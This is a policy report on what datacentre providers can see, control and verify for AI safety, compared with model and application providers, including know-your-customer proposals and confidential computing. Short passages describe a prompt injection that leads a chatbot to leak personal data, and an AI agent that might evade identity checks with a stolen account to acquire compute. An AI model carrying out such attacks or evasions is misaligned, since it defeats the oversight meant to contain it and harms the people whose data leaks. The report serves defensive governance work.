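# AI Safety Duties of Datacentre Providers, Compared with Those of Model and Application Providers

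## The layers of an AI service and the kinds of datacentre provider

Datacentre providers are companies that supply the space, power, chips or rented computing on which other companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their AI safety duties are obligations to help keep those models from doing harm through misuse, theft or failure. Model providers and application providers also have such duties. A model provider trains a model and makes it available. An application provider builds a product on a model and offers it for a particular use, such as sorting job applications or answering patients' questions. Infrastructure, model and application are the three layers of an AI service, and a safety measure that is easy at one layer may be impossible at another.

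*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses a finer division, with seven kinds of actor, from chip makers to end users. It advises lawmakers to regulate by role rather than by company, because one firm can fill several roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications.

A model is a long calculation controlled by billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The developer's software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this across a vast collection of text or images. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some models are open-weight, meaning the provider lets anyone download the file, while other providers restrict access to it. Running a model, also called inference, means using the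 finished weights to turn a new input, such as a question, into an output, such as a reply.

Both activities consist mainly of multiplying and adding huge numbers of decimals. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. If 10,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 100 days, the run comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. One chatbot reply needs a tiny fraction of that, but a popular service produces replies day and night, so running models also fills large datacentres.

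### From the building to the answer

Suppose a health insurer wants a chatbot to explain test results and discuss symptoms with its members. The chatbot depends on a building with a heavy electricity supply, cooling and fibre-optic links. The building's owner may be a company such as Equinix or Digital Realty, which is responsible for physical security, power and cooling and leaves the computers to its tenants. Another company, such as CoreWeave, installs servers containing Nvidia's AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), maintains them and rents them out. A model provider rents thousands of these servers to train a model, then rents more, from the same company or another, to run it. The insurer pays the model provider for access. It also writes the chatbot's standing instructions, connects it to members' records, decides which questions it must refuse, and puts its own name on the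 product.

Oswell, a chatbot that the US health insurer Oscar offers its members, is a real example of the upper part of this chain. It draws on medical records and plan documents, and Oscar (2025) describes it as "powered by OpenAI", so Oscar is the application provider and OpenAI the model provider. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT's health service, which reached US users in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Lower in the chain, a single firm can supply much of the industry. CoreWeave has 43 datacentres with more than 850 megawatts of active power and serves nine of the ten leading model providers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

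If the chatbot gives a member dangerous advice, several parties might have prevented it. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a similar case, in which the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims, the deployer could have added guardrails or warnings, and the user could have checked the answer. They expect reasonable people to disagree about which would have been cheapest or most effective. The owners of the building and the chips could also have switched off the machines, but that would have stopped every correct answer as well.

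### Four kinds of datacentre provider

Datacentre providers differ in how much of the service they run themselves.

| Kind of provider | What the provider supplies and runs | What the customer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation landlord | Building, power, cooling, connections | Its own machines and everything on them |
| GPU cloud renting out whole machines | Chips, servers and the network between them, in its own or a leased building | The model and the application, and often the operating system |
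| Large cloud renting out virtual machines | The same, plus the software that divides each machine among customers | An operating system inside its share of the machine, the model, the application |
| Managed model service | Everything up to and including the running model | Its prompts, settings and application |

A colocation provider does not need a login to its tenants' computers. A GPU cloud owns the chips. When it rents out a whole machine, known as bare metal, the customer's programs run directly on the hardware at full speed. The cloud provider must still keep customers' traffic separate. CoreWeave does this with network cards that have their own processors and take over networking and security work from the main machine.

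Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud also own AI chips and rent them out, more often as virtual machines. The cloud company's software splits a physical computer into several simulated ones and keeps control of them, running beneath whatever the customer installs.

In a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, the cloud company runs the model and customers send it prompts. Nscale, a GPU cloud that sells a similar service, maintains the base model's weights, the software that serves the model and the chips it runs on. The customer is responsible for prompts, application code and legal compliance. Nscale says it has no view of the substance of the customer's decisions in those areas, although its own machines process the prompts. The insurer could buy from any of these four kinds of provider, and would have less work left to do with each step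 down the table.

### What counts as a duty

Some duties bind much more strongly than others. A statute binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court enforces it. One example is the US health-privacy law HIPAA, which would affect the insurer's chatbot. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that datacentres handling health data under HIPAA must already take physical and cybersecurity precautions.

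A licence condition binds a company that wants permission to do something, and the company can lose that permission if it breaches the condition. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could tie security requirements to a licence to acquire AI chips, much as the United States already attaches conditions to some exported equipment. A contract term binds the parties who signed, and usually only they can enforce it. Cloud companies set out most of what they forbid customers to do in their terms of service. Little except concern for its reputation holds a company to a voluntary commitment, such as the security promises that leading AI companies gave the White House in 2023.

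The same measure can take all of these forms. A guarded server room may be a statutory requirement for patient records, a contractual promise to a bank, and good practice for everyone else. Readers who are told that a datacentre provider "must" do something therefore learn little unless they also know who can enforce the obligation and how.

### The shared responsibility model

Under the shared responsibility model, long established in cloud computing, the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. CU Research Computing's *Shared Responsibility Model* explains that, in AWS's version, AWS manages the infrastructure and customers manage their use of it. Oracle's *Security Responsibilities* makes the company responsible for physical security, control over its own operators' access and the patching of infrastructure, and makes customers responsible for securely configuring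 whatever they rent. The cloud company is therefore at fault if a thief walks out with a disk, while a customer such as an insurer is at fault if it leaves its members' records open to the internet without a password.

CoreWeave publishes a table that applies the idea to AI chips, layer by layer. The dividing line is the node, a single computer within a cluster. CoreWeave manages the building, power, cooling, network, servers and chips, as well as the operating system image, the drivers and the software that schedules jobs across the cluster. The customer manages the programs it runs, the packages that contain them and all its data. In a few rows, CoreWeave and the customer share the work. CoreWeave publishes new versions of the operating system and the customer decides when to install them, until a version reaches the end of its life and CoreWeave moves the customer off it. CoreWeave provides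 storage space but does not organise or protect what customers keep there, and it opens customer data only where critical operations require it.

The boundary depends on the product as much as on the company. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which formally sets out the split, makes customers who rent virtual servers responsible for the operating system inside them. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* warns that customers of whole-machine GPU clouds take on much more of the security work than customers of other clouds. Cisco sells products for that work. CoreWeave's table is a partial counterexample, because CoreWeave maintains the operating system and drivers on whole machines itself.

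CoreWeave wrote its table to show customers who is responsible for a fault and when to open a support ticket. CoreWeave must replace a chip that fails in the middle of a conversation, but the customer is responsible for a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, because the chatbot is part of what the table calls "your workloads".

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

Ordinary cloud security has two parties, and an AI product often has four or five. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, extended the model to them in May 2026. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) has five layers:

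- AI business and usage: the organisation that uses the system, its policies and its sector's regulations
- AI information: the data that go in and out, and who may reach them
- AI application: the product, with its safety systems and its connections to other software
- AI platform: the machinery that serves and adapts models, including the chips
- AI model provider: training data, training and the testing of the model itself

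The central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do part of the work or support it. CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that reveals personal data from a database after an attacker types text that tricks the model into ignoring its instructions (a prompt injection). The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such tricks and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for the isolation between customers that limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is accountable for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and having an incident plan. Without such a division, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration, the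 cloud provider to blame its customer and the application team to blame the model's limits.

Providers have the fewest duties when they only rent out infrastructure. When a customer runs its own model on rented machines, CoSAI makes the provider responsible for computing, storage, networking, the separation of tenants and control over access to the infrastructure. The customer is responsible for the operating system, the software that serves the model, the guardrails and the monitoring, and is fully accountable for how the model behaves. CoSAI's summary matrix is less clear. It labels every layer of rented infrastructure "customer-owned" in one row and "provider-managed" in the next, which is hard to reconcile with a rule of one accountable party. The detailed appendix resolves this by assigning accountability to the customer.

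The CoSAI framework sets no penalties and assigns no liability, leaving both to regulation and contracts. It becomes a duty only where a law or an agreement adopts it. Like the older cloud model, it divides work between parties who want the same system to be safe, so it does not address customers who intend harm. If a customer rents a thousand machines to build a tool for fraud, the framework makes that same customer accountable for the tool.

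### Four proposed roles

Heim and colleagues, a group drawn largely from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford, argue that governments regulating the most advanced models depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. They propose using datacentre providers as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, as governments already use banks against money laundering and airlines for passenger security. They say expressly that the scheme should complement rules on developers, not replace them.

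A datacentre provider would have four roles. As a securer, it would protect models, training data and infrastructure from theft and attack. This role is the closest to the shared responsibility model. The group stresses that a provider's defences achieve little if the AI company is careless with its own. As a record keeper, the provider would keep basic records of who its customers are and how much computing they use, so that investigators can trace a system after an incident. Providers already collect much of this information for billing.

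As a verifier, the provider also checks what customers claim. Heim and colleagues imagine a law requiring developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. If a customer declares that it is training several small models that fall under the limit, the provider compares the declaration with the computing actually used and flags any mismatch for investigation.

Finally, as an enforcer, the provider refuses, slows or withdraws service. The group wants to keep enforcement separate from verification, because a provider might cut off a customer based on information from the police, while a violation it discovers itself might call for a report to the authorities rather than a shutdown. Reporting to government is also separate, since in many cases the provider would keep its records private until a law or warrant required it to disclose them.

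In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged some of these roles more feasible than others. They rated record keeping and closing accounts highly feasible. Existing security seemed adequate against opportunists but not against well-resourced, persistent attackers, and providers could not check the details of a customer's code or training data without looking at them directly. These judgements concern what the technology allows and do not come from a working scheme, and Heim and colleagues say they are not offering a finished policy. Their main legal example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

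Heim and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to customers that use enough computing to build or run the most advanced models, including companies that use their own datacentres. They exclude managed model services from their definition of a provider, though they think the same roles could be useful there. The scheme would barely affect the health insurer with its chatbot, but the company that trained the underlying model on thousands of rented machines would have to answer to its datacentre provider as well as to the state.

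## What a datacentre provider can see and control

To enforce a rule, a datacentre provider needs some sign that a customer is breaking it and a way to respond. Providers' billing and maintenance records show a good deal about how much computing a customer uses, but much less about what the customer uses it for.

### Signals

All four kinds of provider know who signed the contract and who pays. Heim and colleagues found, from interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers, that a customer's file can include legal names, bank details, tax numbers, identity documents, and the IP addresses and time zones people log in from. Customers supply much of this information themselves, and dishonest customers can fake what they supply.

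A GPU cloud or large cloud also knows which chips it has allocated, how many and for how long, because it charges for them. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours, and multiplying those hours by the chip's top speed gives the most computing the customer could have done. The provider cannot tell from these figures whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones, served a chatbot or left the machines idle for a week. A colocation landlord does not allocate chips, so it has to estimate their number from the racks it can see and the electricity they use.

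Electricity use is the best signal of computing activity for a provider that rents out datacentre space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 monitoring and control mechanisms, notes that facilities already meter their power. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a constant 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can also draw heavy power for days. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead someone to mistake such work for AI training. Cloud providers can measure the power of a single machine or chip, which shows whether it is busy, though power does not rise in exact proportion to the work done.

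Cloud providers meter the data entering and leaving their networks, and sometimes charge for it. CoreWeave's *More visibility, fewer issues* describes a live display of traffic between each machine and outside internet addresses, such as a site where a customer downloads model weights. Inside the datacentre, heavy traffic between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world while it is running, whereas a chatbot service must do so constantly. Encryption hides the content of the traffic, and a customer can disguise its destination by sending it through an intermediary.

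Telemetry consists of readings from a machine, such as its temperature and memory use. CoreWeave installs NVIDIA's monitoring tool on all its servers and runs the system that collects and stores the readings. The tool measures the share of time that a chip's matrix-multiplication units are active. Crusoe, another GPU cloud, estimates the chip's speed by multiplying that share by its theoretical maximum speed, a formula given in Crusoe's *CMK Telemetry*. If the units are active 40% of the time on a chip that could perform 1,000 trillion operations a second, the estimate is 400 trillion. Researchers have had some success using telemetry to infer what type of job a machine is running, but mostly when nobody was trying to disguise the job.

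A cloud provider can see how much storage a customer uses and when the customer reads or writes data. From outside, a training dataset may look much like a film archive of the same size. Prompts and outputs normally pass through the provider's own software only in a managed model service.

| Signal | Providers that have it | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing data | All four | Who signed and who pays | Owners behind a front company; the true purpose |
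| Number and type of chips | All but the landlord, which can only estimate | The largest job the customer could run | Whether it runs one job or many |
| Hours used | All but the landlord | A ceiling on total computing | Idle time and type of job |
| Power draw | All four; the landlord by room or rack, the others often by machine | Whether machines are busy | Whether the work is AI |
| Network volume and destinations | All but the landlord, unless it also supplies the connection | Which machines work together and whom they contact | Encrypted content; destinations behind an intermediary |
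| Chip telemetry | Most GPU clouds and managed services; some large clouds | How hard the chips work, and hints of the type of job | Code, data and the model's abilities |
| Storage | All but the landlord | Volume and timing | What the files contain, if the customer holds the keys |
| Prompts and outputs | Managed model services | What users ask and what the model answers | The user's reason for asking |

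### Levers

Admission is the only control a provider can apply before any computing takes place. The provider can decline a customer or an order, or ask for more information before accepting. Quotas limit how many chips a customer can have at once or, for a colocation landlord, how much power and space. They matter most for large training runs, which need thousands of chips together, but a customer can try to get round them by opening a second account or using a second provider.

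A cloud provider can also restrict network traffic. On some machines, CoreWeave can run firewall software on the processors in its network cards. Cutting a chatbot off from the internet ends its service immediately, but a training run that already has its data could continue.

Whoever controls a machine can stop it. CoreWeave already withdraws faulty machines by marking them so that its scheduling software sends them no new work, and it could in principle do the same to the machines of a customer under investigation. A landlord can only cut the supply to a rack or a room, which is much less precise. Terminating the account removes the customer's access, although any weights the customer has copied elsewhere will still work.

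| Lever | Providers that can use it | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | All four | Keeps a customer out | The provider must decide before it has seen any activity |
| Quotas | All four; the landlord limits power and space | Cap the size of a job | Customers can split work between accounts or providers |
| Network rules | All but the landlord, which can only disconnect links it supplies | Block destinations or isolate machines | A job that needs no outside connection continues |
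| Power | All four, if the managed service controls its own machines | Stops the machines | Harmless work on them stops too |
| Termination | All four | Ends the customer's access | Copies held elsewhere are unaffected |

On rented machines, all these controls apply to a customer or a machine. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not single out a particular model to shut down without looking at the customer's code or data. If a provider learns that one of a customer's fifty jobs is harmful, it may have to ask the customer which one it is or stop all fifty.

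### Why the operator normally cannot read the customer's work

Datacentre providers have deliberately given up much of their ability to read what is on the machines they own, partly because customers would otherwise hesitate to put trade secrets on them.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta bars CoreWeave from accessing, using or sharing what Meta uploads or creates on the service, except as needed to run the service or obey the law. This covers code, training data, weights and stored prompts. CoreWeave does not have to check this material for legal problems. It may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics for its own purposes, as long as the statistics do not identify Meta or its users.

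CoreWeave may also disclose information to a government to comply with a court order or deal with fraud and security problems. A general suspicion that one of Meta's models had become dangerous would not obviously qualify. A regulator that wanted routine reports on named customers would probably need a law requiring them, even though the provider already has the figures.

Encryption can also limit what a provider sees, depending on who holds the keys. Microsoft encrypts stored data so that a technician who handles a disk cannot read it, but by default Microsoft generates and stores the keys. Customers can manage their own keys instead, and Microsoft says its employees cannot directly access these. CoreWeave offers customer-managed keys for one of its storage products. Even when customers manage the keys, a program ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing with it, so the data is readable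 in the machine's memory.

AWS tries to close that gap by keeping its own staff out of the machines. Its Nitro system is the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines. According to AWS, nobody can log in to the underlying computers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff can do maintenance only through a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of the commands gives access to customer data. As a result, engineers cannot investigate some rare faults on the machine where they occur, and have to reproduce them with the customer on separate test hardware. AWS (2026) also cites its service terms, which make the technical restriction a contractual one as well.

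Microsoft allows its engineers more access. They have no permanent right to see customer content, but they can request temporary access to fix a fault, and Microsoft limits that access to the task and logs it. If the customer has switched on a service called Customer Lockbox, Microsoft can send the customer a request for approval when, for example, an engineer needs to enter the customer's virtual machine by remote desktop.

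A GPU cloud that rents out a whole machine may run no software of its own beneath the customer's system, which gives it one less way to reach the customer's data. But CoreWeave supplies the operating system and drivers on many of its machines, so keeping its staff away from customer data seems to depend more on contract and internal discipline than at AWS. In each case, customers rely heavily on the provider's own account of its system and on whatever audits support it.

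### Confidential computing

Confidential computing reduces that reliance by having the chips themselves protect data while a program is using them. The process works as follows when a customer rents a virtual machine with an AI chip:

1. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company cannot obtain. The company's software can still start or stop the virtual machine, but if it tries to read the memory it gets unreadable data.
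2. The processor also blocks the AI chip from reading that memory directly. NVIDIA gets round this with driver software inside the protected virtual machine, which encrypts data and places them in a shared area of memory. The AI chip collects the data from there and decrypts them inside its own protected memory.
3. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software that has started and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation.
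4. The customer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software it expected.
5. Only then does the customer's own key server release the key that unlocks the weights or data. If the operator has altered the software, the fingerprint will not match and the customer can withhold the key.

According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, confidential computing can protect model weights, prompts and training data on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. For AI laboratories that rent whole machines, NVIDIA describes a version in which the tenant controls all the software. The tenant must still trust its own administrators but does not have to trust the infrastructure owner.

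Customers may find confidential computing hard to use even when their chips support it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) described software support as still arriving in stages. NVIDIA has reported that turning the feature on caused little loss of speed when running Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell chips, but NVIDIA sells the chips and ran the test itself, and the test covered inference rather than training.

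The operator of a confidential machine can still count chips and hours, measure power and network traffic, and turn the machine off. It may lose some chip telemetry, because detailed readings can leak information about the data. Heim and colleagues see a benefit for customers abroad, because a government cannot force a provider to hand over data that the provider cannot read. But the same protection would also cover a customer training a model for fraud, and an investigator with a valid warrant would have to get the evidence from the customer.

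### Proving one fact about a job

The same hardware could give regulators information they cannot get from a provider today. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can rely on an attestation, so a customer can show one to a regulator or to the datacentre provider.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how a model scored on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The developer and the regulator agree on a testing program and record its fingerprint. The program runs in protected memory, where it loads the weights, runs the test and releases only the score and a fingerprint of the weights. The attestation ties the score to the agreed program, and neither the regulator nor the datacentre provider sees the weights. Without the fingerprint of the weights, the developer could submit a weaker model than the one it sells.

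AWS already lets customers prove to any party that a virtual machine is running only trusted software, drivers and start-up processes. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains that, with suitable settings, a customer can also lock its own staff out of the machine. These proofs establish which software is running on the machine, but not whether that software is safe or what the customer is running on other machines.

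Proofs about the model itself are less developed. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought customers might eventually be able to prove a test result, or whether they had trained on a certain dataset, but nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. Organisations including OpenMined and Mithril Security were working on private audits of finished models. Audits of training had received less attention, and one method from 2023 still required the developer to share sensitive data with the checker.

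In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reported on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They thought chips could support private reports of the computing, data and techniques used in training. They also listed unsolved problems, including physical tampering, leaks of trade secrets and the variety of ways developers connect their chips. Verification is even harder for large training runs, which use thousands of machines. To prove that a run's total computing stayed below a limit, a developer would have to account for every machine that took part, including any in another company's datacentre.

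Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips might help, but Ansari says they need further research and development. NVIDIA's H100 chip already counts its operations, but NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a customer determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. Even if chip companies started now, regulators could not rely on such meters until the early 2030s.

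### What this means for duties

Two customers might each rent 1,000 identical chips for a month, one to search for new antibiotics and the other to design toxins. Their bills, power use and telemetry could be almost the same. A government can reasonably require the provider to identify both customers, record how much computing each uses, and act if either exceeds a size limit or contacts a prohibited destination, but it can't expect the provider to tell from those records alone which customer is designing toxins.

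A provider also can't infer much about a model's abilities from the size of the job. Heim and colleagues argue that new abilities tend to appear first in models trained with the most computing power, which is a good reason to watch the largest customers. But a customer can adapt an existing open-weight model with far fewer chips, and the provider would have little reason to notice. On rented machines, evidence of a dangerous ability or a harmful purpose will usually have to come from elsewhere, such as the customer's own tests, a victim's complaint or a police investigation. Except in a managed model service, a duty to act on such evidence is much more practical than a duty to discover it.

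## Checking who the customer is

When the police warn a datacentre provider about a company, the provider can act only if it knows which accounts belong to that company. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks run these checks to keep out money launderers, and US officials and lawmakers have proposed them for rented computing power since 2021.

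Cloud companies consulted by the US Department of Commerce in 2021 said they had no uniform set of questions for customers but normally required an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on foreign cloud customers.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a newly founded company asks a GPU cloud for 2,000 chips for three months. A thorough check, combining the practice of banks with the main proposals for computing, would run as follows:

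1. **Collect.** The provider asks for the company's registered name and address, its directors and owners, the source of its money and the purpose of the job. This catches little by itself, but a dishonest customer has to make false statements that later steps may expose.
2. **Verify.** The provider compares the answers with company registers, identity documents and payment details. This can catch invented companies, forged papers and oddities such as a research laboratory whose bills an unrelated trading firm pays.
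3. **Screen.** The provider looks up the company, its directors and its owners on government sanctions and export-control lists. This catches a listed company or person using a real name.
4. **Look harder at large orders.** Above a set amount of computing, the provider asks for more proof and watches for activity that does not fit the stated purpose. If the customer said it would run a chatbot but its machines exchange almost no data with the outside world, the provider should ask why.
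5. **Keep records.** The provider stores the answers, the evidence and the login addresses. Records stop nobody at the time, but they can lead investigators from an attack to a person.
6. **Refuse or report.** The provider turns away a customer it cannot verify, and tells the government about one that fits an official description of high risk. Some honest customers will also fail, so they need a way to appeal.

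The customer's stated purpose is the hardest answer to check. A provider can look up a director's name in a register, but has no similar way to confirm what a company intends to do with 2,000 chips.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed early plan for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted to close a gap in US export law that let Chinese companies rent the best American AI chips even though they could not buy them. The paper opposed a complete ban on renting, partly because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported.

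Full checks would apply only to customers that used about as much computing power as training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had taken. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that this training had cost $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They expected that number to grow as developers trained larger models, and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

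For each of these customers, the provider would record the company's legal form, directors and board members. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. The details would include aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. The provider would report customers on sanctions lists, customers with strong ties to a country of concern, and requests for far more computing than the leading models need. A customer that could not explain where its money came from might lose access.

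Some customers buy computing by the hour, so neither they nor the provider knows in advance how much they will use. Egan and Heim suggest warning a customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access at 100% if the customer has not passed the check. They expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use either very little computing or a huge amount. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which gives the provider time to ask questions.

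### How far the comparison with banks holds

The history of banking suggests that a reporting law achieves little until someone enforces it. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim note that banks then filed many more reports and customers became more evasive.

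A computing regulator would have fewer companies to supervise than a banking regulator. In 2023, the technology newsletter Interconnected noted that the United States had more than 4,000 banks, and named seven cloud companies that mattered for AI. That list now looks too short, since it leaves out GPU clouds such as Crusoe and Nscale, but there are still far fewer companies able to host the largest training runs than there are banks.

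Large training runs are also harder to split up than cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers made several smaller deposits instead. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000. But the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly over fast connections, so a developer that spreads them across ten providers will lose much of their usefulness.

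Banks have other advantages, however. A bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, which is much more direct evidence of a suspected crime than a count of chip-hours. Banks also belong to an international system in which the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. Datacentre providers have no equivalent, and US competition law may restrict them from comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others.

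### The US proposal on foreign customers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Department of Commerce to require US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the department to require foreign resellers to verify customers too, and cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

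In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, proposed a rule to carry out both orders. The identity checks would have covered any rented service, however small, on which customers could run their own software, from a free trial to a whole machine. Managed model services would probably have fallen outside the rule, and so would colocation landlords, which don't rent out computers.

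Every new customer would have had to give a name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the provider would have recorded the IP addresses used to reach the account. The minimum list did not include the purpose of the work, and the Bureau left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome. Providers would have verified only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, by any method that gave them a "reasonable belief" of the person's true identity. A foreign customer could therefore try to avoid verification by claiming to be American. The Bureau asked for comments on whether the data would be good enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

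Each provider would have written its own procedure, stating when it would refuse to open an account, let a customer use one while checks continued, or close one. It would have kept records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Each year it would have told the government how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Violations could have brought civil or criminal penalties.

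The rule on training runs was narrower. It would have required a provider to report a foreign customer's identity and the existence of the run if the provider knew the customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Deliberately avoiding the facts would have counted as knowing. The Bureau left the technical definition of such a model for later.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the specific instructions on foreign resellers. His own 2021 order, Order 13984, survived, and a presidential notice of March 2026 (available on govinfo) still lists it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The government therefore still has authority to require basic identity checks, but the Department of Commerce does not appear to have issued the final rule needed to make its proposal binding.

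### California's SB 1047

The federal proposal did not require providers to verify American customers. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should also check domestic customers that use enough computing to build the most advanced models. That year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required something similar.

Most of SB 1047 dealt with model developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster as a set of machines that were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, and could be used to train AI. The smallest cluster that met this definition would take about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The bill covered new models trained with more operations than that if the training also cost more than $100 million.

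When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact and payment details, and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- confirm the information again before each further use on that scale
- keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the cluster, with dates and times
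- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

These duties would have applied to both American and foreign customers, and they included the question about purpose that the federal proposal left out. The operator would still have had to rely partly on the customer's word. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

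### Where checks fail

A shell company has no real business and can exist simply to hide its owner, though its registration papers may be genuine. Owners can also evade the usual definition of a beneficial owner. If five people each hold 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, and the provider must work out whether any of them has substantial control. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal reporting requirement would make owners easier to find, but the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it in March 2025.

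Egan and Heim also suggest that government investigators make spot checks on large customers, which seems practical if there are only a few dozen. Interconnected goes further, proposing that providers automatically report any unknown new customer that starts using AI chips. This would flag some shell companies, but also nearly every genuine start-up.

A thief who takes over a verified customer's account avoids the identity check and inherits the customer's good record. The provider has to notice the change afterwards, perhaps from logins in a new country or a sudden jump in the number of chips in use. The same weakness matters for AI systems acting on their own. Egan and Heim want providers to verify that every customer is a real legal entity, so that a rogue AI system cannot acquire machines for itself. In tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, AI agents could set up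 rented cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks, which an agent with a stolen account might not face.

Resellers buy computing in bulk and sell it on, so the datacentre provider may know the reseller but not the user. Under the 2024 proposal, foreign resellers would have had to run checks as strict as the provider's own. If a provider received evidence that a reseller was not doing so, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The US export rule of November 2026 raises the same problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may now need to know about their customers' customers.

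Small providers may lack the staff to investigate who owns a customer, and a customer that a large cloud turns away can try one of them next. To help, the 2024 proposal let small US resellers adopt their supplier's checking procedure, but it did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, so customers could use those to avoid the checks. A small provider cannot host a training run that needs 10,000 chips, so these gaps matter less for the largest models than for smaller jobs. Heavy requirements could also drive small providers out of business. Interconnected expected customer reporting to strengthen the biggest clouds and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had pushed for such reporting.

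### Privacy, speech and cost

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against broad know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for AI. Its main example is an AI laboratory that must ask a business customer how many of the customer's accounts will be used for cybersecurity work, and what kind of work that will be.

The cost argument is based on evidence from banking. Cato reports that in a single year the US system cost $59 billion, produced 28 million reports and led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority, the IRS. That is about one investigation for every 100,000 reports. These figures leave out investigations by other agencies and any criminals the system deterred, so they understate what the reports achieve. But Congress found in 2001 that the number of reports was interfering with law enforcement. Cato expects AI companies that fear penalties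 to report every borderline case, and wants governments to try tougher sentences, better-funded investigators and stronger cyber defences first.

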